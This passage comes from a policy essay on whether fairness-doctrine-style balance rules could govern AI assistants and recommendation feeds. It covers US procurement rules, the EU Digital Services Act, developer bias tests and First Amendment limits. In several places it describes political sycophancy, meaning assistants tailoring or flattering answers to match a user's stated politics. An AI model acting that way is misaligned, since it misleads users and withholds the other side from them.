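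The doctrine also required stations to cover controversial issues. For an assistant, that might become a duty not to refuse political questions. The rule would have to distinguish an assistant that will not discuss abortion from one that describes both sides but will not choose between them. For a feed, the nearest equivalent is a duty to add news. Adding news slightly reduced polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

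### How much output to judge at once

The FCC judged a station's programming as a whole. The same standard would permit the most divisive design for an AI assistant. Suppose 500 supporters of each party ask once a week about a new tax, which one party supports and the other opposes. The table shows how four assistants would score if a regulator judged each answer, each user's answers over a month, or all the answers together.

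| What the assistant does | Each answer | Each user | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both sides every time | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Argues for the tax one week and against it the next | One-sided | Balanced | Balanced |
| Gives each user their own party's case | One-sided | One-sided | Balanced |
| Argues for the tax to everybody | One-sided | One-sided | One-sided |

An assistant that gave each user their own party's case would produce 500 answers for the tax and 500 against it each week. Its total output would be balanced, but no user would hear the other side. An assistant that argued for the tax to every user would fail all three tests, yet it might still narrow the gap between the parties' supporters, as in the tax-cut example.

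Judging each answer would catch tailoring, but it would also prevent an assistant from doing some legitimate work, such as giving a student preparing for a debate only the strongest case against the tax. Judging the answers each user receives over time would allow that, but the company would have to keep a record of people's political conversations and let a regulator inspect it.

### Complaints, tests and penalties

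Anyone who thought a station was one-sided could record its broadcasts. Often only the user who asked sees an assistant's answer, and users have little reason to complain about an answer that confirms their views. Most complaints would probably come from people who disliked an answer, whether or not it was fair.

A regulator would therefore have to run its own tests, for instance by sending the same question from invented users with different politics. It would need to send each question many times, because answers vary. If an assistant leaves out one side in a tenth of its answers, ten tries will miss the fault about 35% of the time. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 384 answers. The regulator would have to repeat the tests for each issue and after each update, though software could automate most of the testing.

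GSA's June draft let the government run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks and required it to disclose those benchmarks only if it used the results against a contractor. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. It also leaves them unsure of the standard, like the station owners who never knew how much reply time was enough.

Penalties would have to change too. A station could put the missing view on air, but a company could correct an assistant's old answer only if it still had the conversation and could reach the user. A regulator would more likely fine the company or order it to change the model. Such changes are hard to confine to one issue. X's hidden instruction to Grok, for example, also affected its comments about abortion.

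### Two questions under three rules

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the government should tax large fortunes every year, and then whether humans are warming the planet. Each answer can be up to 300 words long. Suppose also that 60 of 100 economists oppose the tax, and 98 of 100 climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet.

| Rule | Tax on large fortunes | Human-caused warming |
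|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 150 words for the tax, 150 against | 150 words for the scientific consensus, 150 for sceptics |
| Proportion to expert opinion | 120 words for the tax, 180 against | 294 words for the consensus, 6 for sceptics |
| Disclosure and choice | Lists its sources and offers a left-wing or right-wing version | Lists its sources and offers a mainstream or sceptical version |

Equal space suits the tax question fairly well, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the tax. On the climate question, it creates false balance by presenting two claims as equally credible when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. An undecided user who gave both sides equal weight would still be undecided after reading the answer.

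Dividing the space in proportion to expert opinion removes most of the false balance but works badly for the tax. Economists know more than most people about whether the rich would move their money abroad, but they have no special authority on whether the tax is fair. If a profession leans to one side politically, the answer would also lean that way.

If a rule required disclosure and a choice of views, officials would not have to decide who is right, but many users would gain little from it. Most people who get news from chatbots do not often click through to the sources, and most of the partisans who could choose a bot in the study by He and colleagues avoided the other side's bot. Offering a choice on the climate question is also a kind of false balance, because it treats a well-supported answer and a mistaken one as matters of taste.

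A better rule might separate factual questions from moral ones. The assistant would follow the evidence on how much money the tax would raise, then present each side's case on fairness in terms that its supporters would accept. Somebody would still have to decide which questions the evidence had settled, and political disputes are often about that.

Balance can also bring an audience closer to the evidence. Magarian's *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* describes how the FCC applied the doctrine to cigarette advertising a few years after the US Surgeon General warned about smoking. The FCC upheld a complaint that the advertisements gave only one side of a public issue, whether smoking was desirable. Tobacco was then the dominant advertiser, so adding the other side gave viewers a more accurate picture. If health warnings had filled the airwaves instead, the same principle could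 have given tobacco companies time to answer them. Whether a balance rule informs or misleads people therefore depends partly on which side they already hear more from.

### The US rule for AI that the government buys

The closest thing to a federal balance rule for AI covers only the models that US agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

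The order does not require a model to present contrasting views. Its ban on intentional encoding would not cover a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training data. The exception for judgments prompted by the user also seems to leave room for political sycophancy. A model could praise the tax to users who said they liked it and criticise it to users who said they disliked it. The order's broader demand that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" might rule out both accidental leans and sycophancy, but the order does not define neutrality.

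The order also doesn't treat both sides' ideas alike. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the associated concepts. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. For example, whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly a factual question. A model that reported evidence that it does could satisfy the truth-seeking principle and still draw a complaint under the neutrality principle.

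Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies in a memo titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to let staff report answers that violate them. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of political bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the memo in May. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

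GSA's contract clause shows how hard it is to turn neutrality into a duty that a company can meet. Pullin and colleagues report that the March 2026 draft required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft required contractors to "ensure" compliance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies objected to the principles, among other things. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

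The final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments. Will reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users seek facts or analysis. But the government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. Officials therefore still have wide discretion over what counts as ideological, even though the contractors' duty is looser.

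### Feeds without profiling in the European Union

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests. They must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to civic discourse and elections. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

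The Act does not require a feed to show contrasting views, and experiments give little reason to expect that turning off profiling would reduce polarisation. Chronological feeds, one way to meet the requirement, had no detectable effect on polarisation on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. A platform could instead rank posts by their popularity among all users. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' model, this would remove personalisation but still reward articles that people with extreme views like and share.

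The duty to reduce risks to civic discourse could go further, but it leaves companies and the European Commission to decide what counts as a risk. The duty could apply to hostile posts as well as one-sided ones, which may be an advantage given the evidence that hostility matters more. The Act was written before AI assistants became popular, so it doesn't fit them well. An assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine, but one that answers only from its training would be harder to classify.

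### How developers test themselves

AI companies have published their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scored the answers for five faults: expressing a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's views, dismissing them, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

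OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those about cooking and computer code. If 3.9% of ChatGPT's answers were political, as in Zu's public conversations, 0.01% of all answers would equal about 0.26% of the political ones, or one in 390.

Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair set the same task from opposing political positions, such as making the case for each party's approach to healthcare. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

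A model can pass this test without giving a balanced answer, because two equally good one-sided essays count as even-handed. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 28% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 46%. A law requiring even-handed treatment of users would therefore be quite different from one requiring both sides in every answer.

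All these models are now out of date, and each company designed its own test. The tests also provide little evidence of how models tailor their answers to a known user, so a regulator that relied only on paired prompts could miss the large shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found when users stated their politics.

### What the First Amendment would allow

Red Lion gives an AI balance rule little support, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and no comparable physical limit restricts the number of feeds or assistants. Supporters of a rule could argue that there are only a few powerful companies, but the Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers in Miami Herald v. Tornillo despite much the same argument. It reasoned that printing replies takes money and space, that editors might avoid controversy to avoid having to print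 replies, and that choosing what to print is the editor's job.

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But a majority said that platforms such as Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they select and order posts in their main feeds under their own content rules. It said a state could not interfere with this expression to impose "its own vision of ideological balance".

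The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and have no content standards of their own, are protected. A feed that ranked posts purely by predicted clicks and replies might therefore have less protection than one whose owner deliberately promoted certain views. Three justices argued that the majority's comments on feeds were not binding.

It is less certain whether an assistant's answers are protected speech. One argument for protection is that developers choose a model's training material and write its instructions, much as a newspaper sets an editorial policy. Another is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. Red Lion itself put the rights of viewers and listeners first.

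On the other side, nobody at the company chooses a particular answer or sees it before the user does. In Moody, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech, but her early ruling did not settle the question.

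If answers count as speech, a duty to give both sides equal space would probably fail for the reasons given in Tornillo. A duty to disclose plain facts, such as an answer's sources, would be more likely to survive. Procurement rules are safer still, because the government may choose what it buys. But the Constitution limits its power to use contracts to control what companies say elsewhere.

### The case for a rule, and the danger of partisan use

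The argument for a balance rule starts from the power of whoever controls the medium. Pickard (2018), in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*, presents the doctrine as a rare American example of positive freedom, meaning the public's freedom to hear a wide range of views rather than a broadcaster's freedom from interference. A company can now change what millions of people hear about politics with one hidden instruction, and most of them would have no way of knowing.

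Magarian describes the case of WLBT, the segregationist station in Mississippi, as perhaps the doctrine's greatest success. WLBT censored news of the civil rights movement, editorialised against integration without airing opposing views, and would not show black and white teenagers dancing together. After the owners lost their licence, a biracial civic group made the station a model of even-handed reporting. Neither the market nor the FCC had produced that result. The FCC renewed the old owners' licence twice, and a federal appeals court reversed it both times.

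The main objection is that governments would use a balance rule against their critics. *Broadcast Localism and the Lessons of the Fairness Doctrine* (Samples 2009), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, gives examples from both parties. In 1963 allies of the Kennedy administration set up a supposedly non-partisan committee to support a nuclear test ban treaty. Whenever a conservative commentator attacked the treaty, the committee demanded time to reply. Listeners heard a second view, as the doctrine intended, but the campaign's success encouraged the Democrats to target conservative broadcasters more widely before the 1964 election.

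In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, an official in the Nixon White House, proposed making local stations answer for bias in network news when they renewed their licences. The administration dropped the idea after protests from broadcasters and newspapers. In 1993, when the Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, Representative Bill Hefner said his bill to restore the fairness doctrine would control talk shows that made "inflammatory and derogatory remarks about our public officials".

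Samples concludes that this pressure silenced small, marginal broadcasters but not the television networks. CBS's temporary halt to analysis of presidential speeches in 1973 suggests that networks sometimes gave way too. Magarian notes that even the doctrine's opponents mostly accepted that the FCC enforced it without overt political bias. The abuse came from presidents and parties who exploited the complaints process. He suggests a revived doctrine should involve Congress and the courts more closely and include rules to stop officials from manipulating enforcement.

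The equal-time rule, which survived the doctrine's repeal, is now a test of this danger. In 2002 the FCC classed ABC's talk show *The View* as a news programme under the rule, so it could interview candidates without offering time to their rivals. The show often criticises Trump, and his FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, has indicated that he will argue it does not qualify for the exemption. Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*, reports that ABC asked the FCC to confirm the exemption, and that the public had submitted more than 77,000 comments by July.

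TechFreedom, the Authors Guild and others called the FCC's action "retaliation against speech disfavored by this administration", according to MediaPost's *First Amendment Watchdogs Blast FCC Over 'The View' Investigation* (2026). Christopher Terry and Erik Ugland compare the treatment of late-night television and talk radio in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026).

The FCC has also investigated eight local ABC stations (Venable, 2026, *ABC's Been Defending The View Against FCC Interference. The Latest Call Out*) and has called for early renewal of ABC's broadcast licences. ABC sued, and in September the government again asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FCC had needed information for an investigation into discrimination (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*).

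Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show has booked fewer candidates since February, a change it made while its exemption was still in dispute. An AI company that relied on federal contracts could respond to an inquiry in the same way, by making its assistant avoid subjects that might annoy the government. Users would find it harder to detect a quiet change in an assistant's answers than viewers do to notice that candidates have disappeared from a talk show.
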